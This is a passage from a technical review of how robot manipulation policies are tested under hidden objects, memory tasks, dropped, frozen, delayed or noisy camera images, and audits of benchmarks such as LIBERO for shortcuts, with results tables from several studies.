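All the demonstrations had boxes at the expected stages. The team tested π0.5 in 100 trials per condition and the other policies in 300, over three training runs. A-FAR, the team's own policy, extends the earlier policy ManiFlow with training on how objects will move.

| Policy | Clean | Expected stages | Random times | Visibility gain at random times |
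|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10.3% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 19.1% |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 34.4% |
| ManiFlow | 45.7% | 60.7% | 15.0% | 28.6% |
| A-FAR | 50.0% | 69.7% | 20.3% | 34.8% |

π0.5 fell from 42% (interval 33–52%) at the expected stages to 4% (2–10%) at random times. Unexpected timing is not the only possible cause. The random condition can have seven interruptions instead of three within the same limit of 20 seconds, so the policy has more to recover from and less time to finish.

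Every policy also did worse with a clear view than with boxes at the expected stages, probably because the policies learned a routine in which the camera moves at certain stages, which fits a clear scene poorly. If testers had compared only those two conditions, π0.5's loss in success would have been −29 points, which would have looked like extraordinary robustness.

The visibility gain measures whether moving the camera helped. After each interruption, the simulator compares the actual view with the view from a camera that had stayed still:

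gain = average over 60 steps of [V(actual camera, xₜ) − V(still camera, xₜ)]

V is the share of the target's pixels that remain visible despite the box, and xₜ is the current state of the objects and the robot. Both terms use the same xₜ, so the gain excludes cases where the arms moved the target into view.

π0.5 uncovered the target about as well as A-FAR but completed the task only a fifth as often. Recovering the view was therefore not enough. One difficulty is that a moving camera changes where everything appears in the image. When Luo and colleagues gave A-FAR positions relative to the camera instead of the robot's base, its visibility gain hardly changed (33.1% against 34.6%), but its success rate at random times dropped from 23% to 11%. Each figure comes from 100 trials of one trained policy.

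Slow replanning may also contribute. ACT replans at every step and lost 9 points between the expected stages and random times. The others replan every 15 steps (0.6 seconds) and lost 38 to 49 points. However, ACT started from a lower score and differs from the others in other ways.

### An object under one of three cups

Moving a camera doesn't help if the information the robot needs is no longer visible from anywhere. Suppose a robot's camera records a person placing a ball under one of three identical cups. The tester chooses the cup at random in each trial, and the robot may lift only one. As with the two boxes in the first section, a policy that uses only the current image can do no better than guess, which succeeds in 1/3 of trials.

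A policy that finds the ball in 6 of 10 trials may seem to remember something. If it is guessing, the probability of at least six correct choices is

Σ C(10, k) (1/3)ᵏ (2/3)¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 6 to 10 = 4,521/59,049 ≈ 0.08

This doesn't rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. Seven correct choices out of ten would, because a guessing policy gets at least that many with a probability of 0.02. So would 12 out of 20, where the probability is 0.01. Ten trials are also too few to detect memory reliably, since a policy whose true accuracy is 60% gets seven or more right only 38% of the time.

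The rules of the test matter as much as the number of trials. If the robot may try three times but doesn't remember earlier attempts, choosing at random among the three cups will find the ball in 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70% of trials. If it remembers which cups it has tried, it will always find the ball, even without knowing where the ball was at the start.

Dropped objects and failed grasps have the opposite effect. If the robot carries out 75% of its choices successfully, guessing gives a success rate of 25% and perfect memory gives 75%. Testers should therefore record which cup the robot chose as well as whether it got the ball.

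### Tests of memory

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), a simulated benchmark for a low-cost arm, includes 51 memory trials among its 916. In these trials an object disappears from view, and the policy must remember its position and shape. In one, the robot has to slide a roll of tape backwards until it reaches another object that the camera cannot see during the movement.

The best trained policy was InternW0-Δ, a WAM with built-in memory, which succeeded in 47% of the memory trials (interval 34–60%). A language-model controller that uses GPT-6.1 Sol and leaves grasping to a trained policy did better than all nine trained policies. Three of the trained policies, including π0.5, received the first images of the trial again at every step, a simple form of memory that works as long as the hidden object does not move.

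The memory trials also require precise placement, which was difficult for these policies in the rest of the benchmark. Without matched trials in which the object stays visible, it is unclear whether a failure came from poor placement or from forgetting.

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, propose a way to check whether a policy uses the facts in its memory. Their Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol runs paired trials with the original memory and with altered versions:

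- an exact copy
- a copy with the smallest possible change to a stored number
- a different record that contains the same relevant fact
- a record that contains a different fact

If replacing the original memory changes b of n pairs from success to failure and c from failure to success, the net benefit of the original memory is (b − c)/n and the share of changed outcomes is (b + c)/n. The test shows that the fact itself matters only if replacing the memory with a different fact changes more outcomes than replacing it with another record of the same fact.

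The team tested policies with learned memory on a task called Remember Color. Substituting exact copies of the memory changed no outcomes. The smallest numerical change altered 11.9% of outcomes, a different record of the same fact altered 13.1%, and a different fact altered 14.2%. The policies were sensitive to changes in memory, but there was no clear sign that they used the remembered colour. They succeeded in 34.0% of trials with three colours and 23.5% with five, close to the 33.3% and 20.0% expected from guessing. The task also shows the colour again in the second attempt, so it doesn't strictly require memory of the first.

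The scoring rule matters in Shell Game, a simulated version of the cup task, because it counts any touch of the correct cup as success, even after a wrong choice. With the camera working normally, a policy succeeded in 94.0% of trials with its memory and 93.5% without it. In a separate set of trials, the first cup the robot visited was correct in only about half of the successes, with or without memory. When the camera went black early in the trial, memory raised success from 69.5% to 73.5%, a small but statistically detectable gain.

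ChainBench, the team's own benchmark, avoids repeated attempts. The robot first sees which of two drawers holds an object. After several unrelated trials it faces two closed drawers and must commit to one, and π0.5 then carries out the choice. The team ran 202 of these sequences:

| Memory | Correct drawer | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Shuffled records | 51.5% | 38.6% |
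| Full | 100% | 74.3% |
| Correct answer supplied | 100% | 74.3% |

Separating choice from execution explains these scores. When the choice was correct, π0.5 completed the task 74.3% of the time, so a policy that chooses correctly 53.0% of the time should succeed in about 39.4% of cases (0.530 × 74.3%), close to the observed 39.1%. With full memory, all the remaining failures came from execution.

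In a further test with 401 sequences, changing the stored fact changed every decision, while substituting a different record of the same fact changed none. The protocol can therefore detect the use of a remembered fact, although it detected no such use in any of the learned memories that the team tested. The system in this test was much simpler than a learned memory, since it used a fixed procedure to look up the answer in records that the researchers had prepared.

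## Simulated tests with dropped, frozen, late or noisy images

A loose cable, a congested network or a slow computer can leave a policy with a black or outdated image while the robot keeps moving. These camera faults occur whether or not the task needs the missing information at that moment. The masks in the previous section covered chosen objects, but camera faults usually affect the whole image and can change from one frame to the next. A test therefore has to specify which frames go missing and what the policy receives instead.

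### Fault models

Suppose a camera takes images at a fixed rate, and a working system gives the policy image k at step k.

| Fault | What the policy receives at step k | Age of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | An image with every pixel at zero | None, because it shows no moment at all |
| Last frame held | Image k if it arrives, otherwise the same image as one step earlier | Zero after an arrival, then one frame more for each missing image |
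| Freeze | The image from the step when the fault began | Grows for as long as the fault lasts |
| Fixed delay | The image from d frames earlier | Always d frames |

Testers also choose which frames go missing. With independent random drops, every frame has the same probability q of going missing, whatever happened to the frame before it. With burst drops, several consecutive frames go missing. If a protocol is described only as "30% of frames dropped", readers can't tell which pattern was used or whether the policy received black frames or old ones.

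### How old the image is

Take independent drops with the last frame held. The policy's image is a frames old if the latest a frames are missing and the one before them arrived, so

P(age = a) = (1 − q) qᵃ

The mean age is the sum of a(1 − q)qᵃ over all a, which equals q/(1 − q) frames. The probability that the image is at least m frames old is qᵐ.

At 20 Hz, one frame lasts 50 milliseconds. An arm moving at 20 cm/s travels 1 cm in that time, so each frame by which an image is out of date adds 1 cm to the distance between the arm and where the image shows it.

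| Drop rate | Mean age | Mean position error at 20 cm/s | Probability of an image at least 250 ms old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 ms | 0.1 cm | 0.001% |
| 30% | 21 ms | 0.4 cm | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50 ms | 1 cm | 3% |
| 80% | 200 ms | 4 cm | 33% |
| 90% | 450 ms | 9 cm | 59% |

The position error is proportional to speed. At 50 cm/s, a 50% drop rate gives a mean error of 2.5 cm.

If only the arm has moved, an old image from the scene camera still shows the objects in the right places. It shows only the arm in the wrong place, and current proprioception can in principle correct that. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its old image shows every object in the wrong place relative to the gripper.

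### Why bursts do more harm

Suppose that a share q of all frames is still missing, but in bursts with a mean length of L frames and the same chance of ending at every frame. A share q/L of all frames are then the first of a burst, and a burst lasts at least a frames with probability (1 − 1/L)ᵃ⁻¹. For a of 1 or more,

P(age = a) = (q/L)(1 − 1/L)ᵃ⁻¹

and the mean age is q × L frames. Independent drops are the special case in which L is 1/(1 − q).

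When 10% of frames are missing, the image is on average 0.11 frames old if drops are independent, and one frame old if they come in bursts that last ten frames, or half a second, on average. The image is at least 250 ms old 0.001% of the time with independent drops and 6.6% of the time with bursts. It becomes that old at least once in about 0.2% of ten-second trials with independent drops and about three quarters of those with bursts.

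Whether frames go missing singly or in bursts matters because most tasks tolerate small errors. At 20 cm/s, a grasp with 3 cm to spare tolerates any number of single missing frames, but a gap of five frames can make it fail. If one missing frame were enough to fail a trial, bursts would cause fewer failures, because about a tenth of the trials with bursts would have no missing frames.

### Drops between planning steps

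A policy that executes action chunks uses only the images at its planning steps. If it plans every ten frames, dropping any of the nine images in between has no effect. A burst of five dropped frames falls entirely between planning steps half the time, but a burst of ten always includes a planning step, and the plan made at that step controls the next ten steps. Drops between planning steps can still affect policies that take several past images as input.

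Chunks also make the robot act on old images, even when every image arrives. *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026) defines action age as the time between taking an image and executing a motion based on it. With a new plan every ten steps at 20 Hz, action age runs from 0 to 450 ms and averages 225 ms. If each image has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, that average rises by only 50 ms. A policy that works with chunks of this length should therefore tolerate moderate random drops, and a test that uses only such drops is unlikely to reveal differences between policies.

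### Black and frozen cameras

A fault that lasts until the end of the trial affects every later plan. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two such faults in LIBERO. In each trial, they blacked out or froze either the scene camera or the wrist camera while the other kept working. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, each with and without proprioception. The table gives success rates in per cent for faults that began at the start of the trial, with 450 trials per condition from the Spatial, Object and Goal suites.

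| Policy | Proprioception | Clean | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 | No | 94.4 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Yes | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | No | 97.1 | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Freezing a camera lowered success at least as much as blacking it out in every row. In LIBERO-VPro, too, all three VLAs did worse with a stale scene image than with none. Proprioception raised success by 20 points for π0.5 and 17 points for GR00T N1.7 when the scene camera was black, but by at most 6 points when a camera was frozen. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

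In a second experiment, on LIBERO-Spatial only, the fault began shortly after the gripper closed. Each condition had 150 trials.

| Policy | Proprioception | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 66.0 | 6.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 |
| π0.5 | No | 27.3 | 7.3 | 20.0 | 42.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Yes | 72.7 | 9.3 | 58.0 | 26.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | No | 65.3 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 9.3 |

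Later faults did less damage, partly because less of the task remained. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) also notes, in its summary of earlier robustness tests, that early action errors have more time to build up. The exception was the scene camera, where a late freeze was almost as harmful as an early one. The frozen image still shows the gripper at the object while the arm carries the object away. A frozen wrist image may be less misleading at this stage, because the held object moves with the camera and stays in the same part of the picture.

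Contrary to the general pattern, π0.5 without proprioception succeeded more often with a frozen wrist camera (42.7%) than with a black one (20.0%), a gap too large to attribute to chance. A frozen image at least shows that the gripper is closed on an object, which this version of the policy has no other direct way to measure.

### What the success rates hide

Black and frozen cameras both cause most trials to fail, but the robot behaves differently in those failures. Suh and colleagues counted trials in which a contact force stayed above 100 newtons for five consecutive readings (about a quarter of a second) and trials in which any joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit. The table gives percentages of LIBERO-Spatial trials for the versions with proprioception and faults from the start.

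| Policy and fault | Success | Sustained high force | Joint over speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, clean | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, scene black | 23.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, scene frozen | 2.7 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| π0.5, wrist black | 21.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, wrist frozen | 0.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, clean | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, scene black | 44.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, scene frozen | 7.3 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
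| GR00T N1.7, wrist black | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GR00T N1.7, wrist frozen | 0.0 | 28.0 | 82.0 |

GR00T N1.7 almost always failed with a faulty wrist camera, but it exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82% of trials when the camera froze and only 3.3% when it went black. With π0.5, the robot displaced another object by more than 2 cm in 42.7% of trials when the wrist camera froze and 5.3% when it went black. Failed trials run longer than successful ones, which leaves more time for such events, but the success rates under the two faults are too similar for this to explain such large gaps.

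Freezing probably leads to extreme motion because the policy keeps commanding a motion that suits the old image, and no new image shows that the arm has already completed it. Suh and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each motion command and the command at the same step of the matching clean trial, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. With the wrist camera frozen, the median was 1.00 for π0.5 and 0.99 for GR00T N1.7 over the first 20 steps, because the image was still nearly current. Between steps 50 and 79, the medians were −0.10 and 0.07. With a black wrist-camera image, the medians for those later steps were 0.74 and 0.76.

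For wrist-camera faults that began after the gripper closed, most of the excess speed came late. Over the whole trial, the arm moved too fast in 7 to 57 percentage points more trials with frozen images than with blacked-out ones, depending on the policy. In the first 50 steps (2.5 seconds) after the fault, the gap was at most 5 points. A monitor that stopped the arm within that time could therefore prevent much of the dangerous motion.

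Blackout caused more dropped objects than freezing, but the difference is clear only for policies without proprioception. Without it, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of trials after a wrist blackout and 6.7% after a freeze. For GR00T N1.7, the rates were 42.7% and 6.7%. With proprioception, which includes the positions of the gripper's fingers, no rate exceeded 6.7%, and the differences between blackout and freezing could be due to chance.

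### Missing information and misleading images

Suh and colleagues also removed only part of an image, by making the robot or the objects invisible to one camera without changing the physical simulation. The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO-Spatial, with and without proprioception.

| Hidden from one camera | π0.5, with | π0.5, without | GR00T N1.7, with | GR00T N1.7, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
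| Robot, scene camera | 50.7 | 13.3 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Objects, scene camera | 42.0 | 36.0 | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| Robot, wrist camera | 49.3 | 6.7 | 73.3 | 4.7 |
| Objects, wrist camera | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Proprioception partly replaced the image of the robot, since it supplies the same information, but it couldn't replace the wrist camera's view of the objects. The scene camera still showed those objects, but the policies did not make up for the loss with that view.

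Hiding only the objects from the wrist camera lowered success more than blacking out its whole image. With proprioception, π0.5 succeeded in 2.7% of trials when the objects were hidden and 21.3% when the image was black. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 0% and 8.0%, respectively. A wrist view without objects looks like a normal image of an empty table, and a frozen image looks like a normal image of an earlier moment. Both of these plausible but wrong images did more harm than an obviously missing one. Testers who simulate camera failure only with black frames may therefore underestimate its effect.

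### Two remedies and their side effects

One remedy is to include black images in training. Suh and colleagues blacked out one camera in 20% of π0.5's training samples or, when they used both cameras, each camera in 10%. The table gives percentage success rates on LIBERO-Spatial with proprioception.

| Images blacked out in training | Clean | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
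|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Scene | 94.7 | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Either one | 94.3 | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

Training with black images from one camera also helped when that camera froze, but it gave no protection against faults in the other camera. Training with black images from either camera protected against a blackout of either one, but much less against freezing. The lower share of black images explains only part of this, because training with 10% black scene images and no black wrist images still gave 34.3% with a frozen scene camera. A policy that has lost only its scene camera in training may also learn to rely on it less, even when the camera appears to work. A policy that might lose either camera would have to keep using both, so a frozen image could still mislead it.

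Training GR00T N1.7 with black wrist images raised its success on LIBERO-Spatial from 8.0% to 93.3% when the wrist camera went black, but success stayed at zero when the camera froze. Further training of an already competent π0.5 on images up to 40 frames old raised success with a frozen scene camera only from 0% to 7.3%, and success with a frozen wrist camera stayed at zero.

The other remedy needs no retraining. When an image is entirely black or exactly repeats the one before it, the system replaces the network's internal representation of that image with an average over normal training images:

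h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)/N

Here hᵢ is the representation of training image i, and the system calculates a separate average for each camera and each position in the image. Replacing a frozen image's representation with this average removes the misleading content but adds no information about the current scene. For π0.5 with proprioception, replacement raised success from 6.0% to 68.0% with a frozen scene camera and from 0% to 26.0% with a frozen wrist camera. If the wrist camera froze during the grasp, however, replacement lowered success from 68.7% to 47.3%, evidently because the old image was still useful at that point.

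Both remedies can make the robot's failures more hazardous. When the scene camera's images were black, replacing them raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the robot also displaced another object in 13.3% of trials, up from 6.7%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a policy moves less when it receives a black image, and that replacing the image makes it act again without current information. For π0.5 without proprioception, training with black wrist images reduced speeding when the wrist camera froze but raised unintended contact from 5.9% to 10.0% of time steps.

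The detector would also miss a delayed video stream, because the images keep changing and so are neither black nor exact copies of each other. To catch a delay, the system would need reliable timestamps.

### Late images and moved cameras

Liu and Thapa Magar tested delay together with rotation of the scene camera around the workspace. They ran π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial with four camera angles and five delays. All 20 combinations used the same 200 starting states and the same random numbers for generating motions, so matching trials differed only in angle and delay. The table gives success rates in per cent.

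| Camera angle | No delay | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.0 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 91.5 |
| 30° | 89.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 72.0 | 45.0 |
| 45° | 76.0 | 69.0 | 59.0 | 46.5 | 22.5 |
| 60° | 57.5 | 46.5 | 42.0 | 27.0 | 6.0 |

A 400 ms delay reduced performance by 5.5 points from the usual camera angle and by 51.5 points at 60°. If the testers had measured delay only from the usual angle, they would have concluded that it has little effect.

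The study also counted safety violations, in which the robot displaced an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons. If R is the share of trials with a violation, the interaction between angle and delay is

I = R(angle, delay) − R(angle, no delay) − R(0°, delay) + R(0°, no delay)

The interaction between the two effects is zero if they are additive. At 60° and 400 ms it is 58.5 − 21.5 − 8.0 + 4.5 = 33.5 points, with an interval from 25 to 43. It was positive in all ten tasks.

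Liu and Thapa Magar use a safety margin to explain the interaction. Suppose an object is 3 cm from the arm's path, and the rotated camera and the delay each shift the path 2 cm towards it. Neither shift alone causes a collision, but the two together do. Such an interaction can occur without any special link between vision and timing.

The small loss at 0° also depends on how the simulated system used late plans. When a plan arrived 400 ms late, the robot skipped the eight motions whose time had passed and began with the one planned for that moment, so the remaining motions ran at their intended times even though the plan was old.

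*HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a system without this correction. The paper is mainly about a method that turns the image from a moved camera back into the view the policy had in training, but a separate experiment tested delay. OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and π0 received images and joint readings that were 0.25 seconds old. The robot executed each chunk from its beginning, so it repeated motion it had already made. Without the paper's image correction, the policies lost between 15 and 48 points. π0 fell from 44.9% to 13.4% on the long tasks.

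All those trials used moved cameras, and Liu and Thapa Magar also found losses of 17 to 31 points at 200 ms once the camera had moved. So the large losses in *HOMEWARD* can't all be due to repeated motion. Testing at the same camera angle, with and without skipping the outdated motions, would separate the two causes.

Lyu and colleagues also had the robot hold still for 0.25 seconds at every planning step and then act on the image from before the pause. With corrected images, this changed success by between −3.7 and +1.2 points, whereas acting on old observations lowered it by 38 to 70 points. In these static scenes, a late image lowers success because the arm keeps moving in the meantime. However, pausing would slow a policy that executes eight steps per plan at 20 Hz from 0.4 to 0.65 seconds per chunk. Pausing would also not help if a person or conveyor moved the object in that time.

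### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Noise makes an image or reading inaccurate without making it old. Suppose the robot measures an object's position x several times. Each measurement is x + b + ε, where b is an error that stays fixed for the whole trial and ε is a new random error in every frame. After averaging n frames, the variance of the error is

σ_b² + σ_ε²/n

More frames shrink only the second term, just as more trials with the same mugs did in the earlier example.

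Suppose a peg fits only if the measured position is within 1 mm of the truth, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 mm. A single measurement is then accurate enough 38% of the time. If the error is drawn independently for each frame, averaging 16 frames reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 mm, and the result is accurate enough 95% of the time. If the error is drawn once per trial and stays fixed, as with a miscalibrated camera, averaging doesn't help and the figure remains 38%. Two tests with "2 mm of pose noise" can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

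Averaging frames introduces a lag when the arm moves. At 20 Hz, the latest five frames have a mean age of 100 ms, in which time an arm moving at 20 cm/s travels 2 cm. Most policies don't average images explicitly, but frequent replanning can also reduce the effect of random errors, because each new plan can correct an error in the last one. A fixed error, however, pushes every plan in the same direction.

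*HOMEWARD* includes a test of a fixed pose error. Its method draws the arm into the corrected image from joint readings and the calibrated position of the training camera. Lyu and colleagues offset that calibration by a fixed distance and angle in each trial. Errors of up to 10 mm and 1° lowered scores by at most 3.2 points. At 20 mm and 2°, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 71.1% to 58.9% on the long tasks and π0.5 from 92.4% to 86.6%, while π0 did not get worse. The error affected only the drawn arm in the scene view, and the wrist camera still supplied a correct image, so these results are weak evidence about robots that rely on a measured object pose.

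Blur and fog don't average out either, because they remove the same detail from every frame. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every λ pixels by exp(−2π²s²/λ²). When λ is 8, 73% of the contrast remains at s = 1, 29% at s = 2 and less than 1% at s = 4. This steep decline fits the RoboCasa-Shift results, where doubling the blur radius twice took GR00T N1.5 from a loss of 19 points to complete failure.

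### How severity levels relate to real cameras

A severity level such as "noise 3 of 5" has no physical meaning unless the tester links it to a camera. In the usual model of fog, for example, the share of an object's contrast that survives is exp(−βd), where d is the object's distance from the camera and β is about 3 divided by the visibility. In real fog with a visibility of 50 m, an object 1 m away keeps about 94% of its contrast. A synthetic fog that hides half of a tabletop scene therefore doesn't represent weather, though it might stand in for steam or a dirty lens.

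Pixel noise depends on the amount of light. A pixel that collects N electrons has a random error of about √N electrons, so the relative error is 1% at 10,000 electrons and 10% at 100. A working camera is therefore unlikely to produce heavy noise in a brightly lit image, although a faulty one could. Motion blur depends on speed and exposure time. An arm moving at 20 cm/s travels 4 mm during a 20 ms exposure, or about two pixels if an image 256 pixels wide covers 50 cm. The resulting streak runs in only one direction, so it is milder than a two-pixel blur in all directions.

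Testers can measure these quantities before a test. Repeated images of a still scene show how much of the noise changes between frames, and a calibration target can reveal fixed errors. A log of image timestamps gives the drop rate and the lengths of the bursts. Some studies have made related measurements. Liu and Thapa Magar measured 221 ms for one π0.5 chunk on an RTX 3080 graphics card, so their 200 ms delay is within the range of ordinary hardware. Lyu and colleagues measured a colour error of about 30 grey levels out of 255 between a rendered robot and a real camera image. An error of that size in the rendered arm reduced performance by at most 8.8 points.

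### Seventeen perturbations

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested VLAs under 17 perturbations to observations, actions, instructions and the environment. Action perturbations harmed performance most. These alter the commands after the policy has computed them, so they are neither scene variations nor observation faults. VLAs designed to resist visual disturbances were no more robust to the other kinds. As in the LIBERO-Plus tests by Fei and colleagues, the ranking of perturbations depends on how strong the researchers made each one.

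Their training method, RobustVLA, has three parts:

- It trains the policy against the action noise that most increases its training error.
- It trains the policy to produce the same actions when an input changes but the task does not.
- It concentrates on the most harmful input noise by treating each type as one arm of a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner must repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs.

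RobustVLA's bandit uses an upper confidence bound rule. For each noise type, the rule adds the average harm so far to a bonus that is larger for rarely tried types, then picks the type with the highest total. The bonus keeps the bandit from neglecting a type that looked harmless in a few early samples.

On LIBERO, the method raised average success over the 17 perturbations by 12.6 points for π0 and 10.4 points for OpenVLA. The gain may be smaller for other kinds of fault, because training targets the same broad kinds of disturbance as the test. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, for example, training on black images protected some policies well against blackouts but not at all against freezing.

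### Image faults and language models

RoboColiseum, a simulation platform for testing robot policies, includes random frame loss in its standard tests. In *RoboColiseum*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe separate random number streams for different factors, so a tester can add frame loss without changing the random draws for object placement or lighting. This makes paired trials possible.

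In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues used the platform to test four language-model controllers, which received images from a head camera and two wrist cameras. To test robustness, they repeated a set of instruction-following tasks with one kind of change at a time. Scores range from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps.

| Condition | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
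|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99 | 96 | 97 | 86 |
| Background and lighting | 84 | 80 | 81 | 78 |
| Camera position | 85 | 86 | 77 | 72 |
| Image quality | 68 | 18 | 76 | 60 |
| Instruction wording | 86 | 85 | 79 | 77 |
| Robot's starting pose | 79 | 83 | 84 | 80 |

Three of the models lost the most points when image quality was poor, and Claude Opus 5.5 lost about as many as it did when the camera was moved. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 77 points with poor images but only 10 to 16 in the other conditions. An average over all five conditions would have largely hidden this weakness.

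The image-quality score combines frame loss, an obstructed lens and several types of noise, without separate results or severity levels. Frame loss may have had little effect if the system reused the last frame whenever one was dropped. In a related experiment on ten instruction-following tasks, GPT-6 Astra made about 17 motion decisions per trial, so only a small fraction of the camera's images reached the model. Dropped frames would matter more if the system replaced them with black images. Separate scores for the three kinds of fault would show which of them caused Sol's failures.

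The comparison between models is also uncertain because each model attempted each case once and Gemini 4 Argon used a lower reasoning setting than the others. Its responses were too slow at the higher setting.

Language models had no general advantage in robustness here, unlike in the RoboTwin tests with varied scenes. Averaged over the five conditions, the four models lost 13 to 25 points from their unaltered scores. On the platform's public leaderboard, which Yin and colleagues reproduce, π0.5 scored 74.6 for instruction following and 61.3 for robustness, a difference of 13 points. The leading trained policy, Prime-0, scored 89.6 and 86.5, a difference of 3 points. The trained policies had learned from robot demonstrations, possibly with similar variations, whereas the language models had no task-specific training.

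## Audits of what benchmark scores require

The tests in the last three sections alter a task and measure how far a policy's success rate falls. An audit is a check on the benchmark itself. Researchers find out whether a policy could reach the same score without the ability that a high score should demonstrate. If it could, the score is weak evidence of that ability, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds of ability after a high score = odds before × P(high score | ability) / P(high score | no ability)

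If policies without the ability being tested score as high as policies with it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a policy's score doesn't change the odds that it has the ability, no matter how many trials the testers run.

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited five simulated benchmarks for shortcuts to a high score, training data too close to the test, gains too small to be significant, and policies fitted to a narrow test. The benchmarks were LIBERO, RoboCasa, RoboTwin 2.0, SimplerEnv (which reproduces real robot set-ups) and CALVIN (in which an arm carries out chains of five instructions). LIBERO mattered most because 79 papers reported results on it in March 2026 alone.

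### A small policy that cannot read

To look for shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately limited policy, or probe, with about 90 million parameters. It joins a pretrained image encoder to a small network that outputs motions, and it has neither a language encoder nor pretraining on large robot datasets. Instead of an instruction, it receives a task number and learns its own representation of that number. The number can replace the instruction because each LIBERO suite uses the same ten instructions in training and testing. The table gives success rates in per cent.

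| Suite | Probe, best version | Probe, end of training | OpenVLA | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0 | 98.2 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO-Object | 100 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 100 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8 | 94.8 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4 | 88.0 | 53.7 | 98.8 |

The first column overstates the probe's performance because the team saved several versions during training and chose the one that scored best on the test itself. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so other researchers could do the same. Without this selection, the probe's average falls from 97.6% to 95.1%.

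The probe's score shows that a policy can score highly on LIBERO without language understanding, a large model or large-scale robot pretraining. It doesn't show that a policy can manage without images from both cameras, proprioception or the identity of the task, because the probe still receives all of these. Jiang and colleagues claim nothing about the top-ranked policies. They compare LIBERO to a written driving test. Many people who pass drive well, but a pass doesn't prove that someone can drive, because people can pass by memorising the answers.

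The probe did worse on other benchmarks. It completed an average of 3.24 of five tasks on CALVIN's most common protocol, where the best published result is 4.78. It succeeded in about 60% of RoboTwin 2.0 trials, against a best result of 96%, and 19% of RoboCasa trials, against a best of 79%. It scored zero on SimplerEnv, even though the team gave that version of the probe a text encoder.

A probe that finds no shortcut doesn't prove that a benchmark has none, and SimplerEnv turned out to have one. Researchers usually train policies for it on recordings of a real arm, but SimplerEnv doesn't restrict the training data. Jiang and colleagues scripted 120 demonstrations per task in the simulator itself, with objects within a few millimetres of the official starting positions, and trained a 22-million-parameter policy for each of four tasks. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials,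 compared with 92 for X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and broad pretraining. The small policies were trained on simulated images, so a high score alone doesn't show that a policy can transfer what it learned from real images to simulated ones.

### How much of a score depends on the instruction

Testers can also give a trained policy the wrong instruction. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, took the instruction from another task in the same suite but left the scene and the success criterion alone. They then calculated

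language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

For OpenVLA-OFT, the share of successes that depended on the instruction was 2% on LIBERO-Object and 100% on LIBERO-Goal. All ten Goal tasks use the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object the scene identifies the task, and the policy fetched the usual target in 96% of trials even when the instruction named another object. The share also varies by policy, and on LIBERO-Object it was 67% for π0.5 and at least 97% for the original OpenVLA. These figures are upper limits, because a wrong instruction can make a policy fail where it would have succeeded with no instruction.

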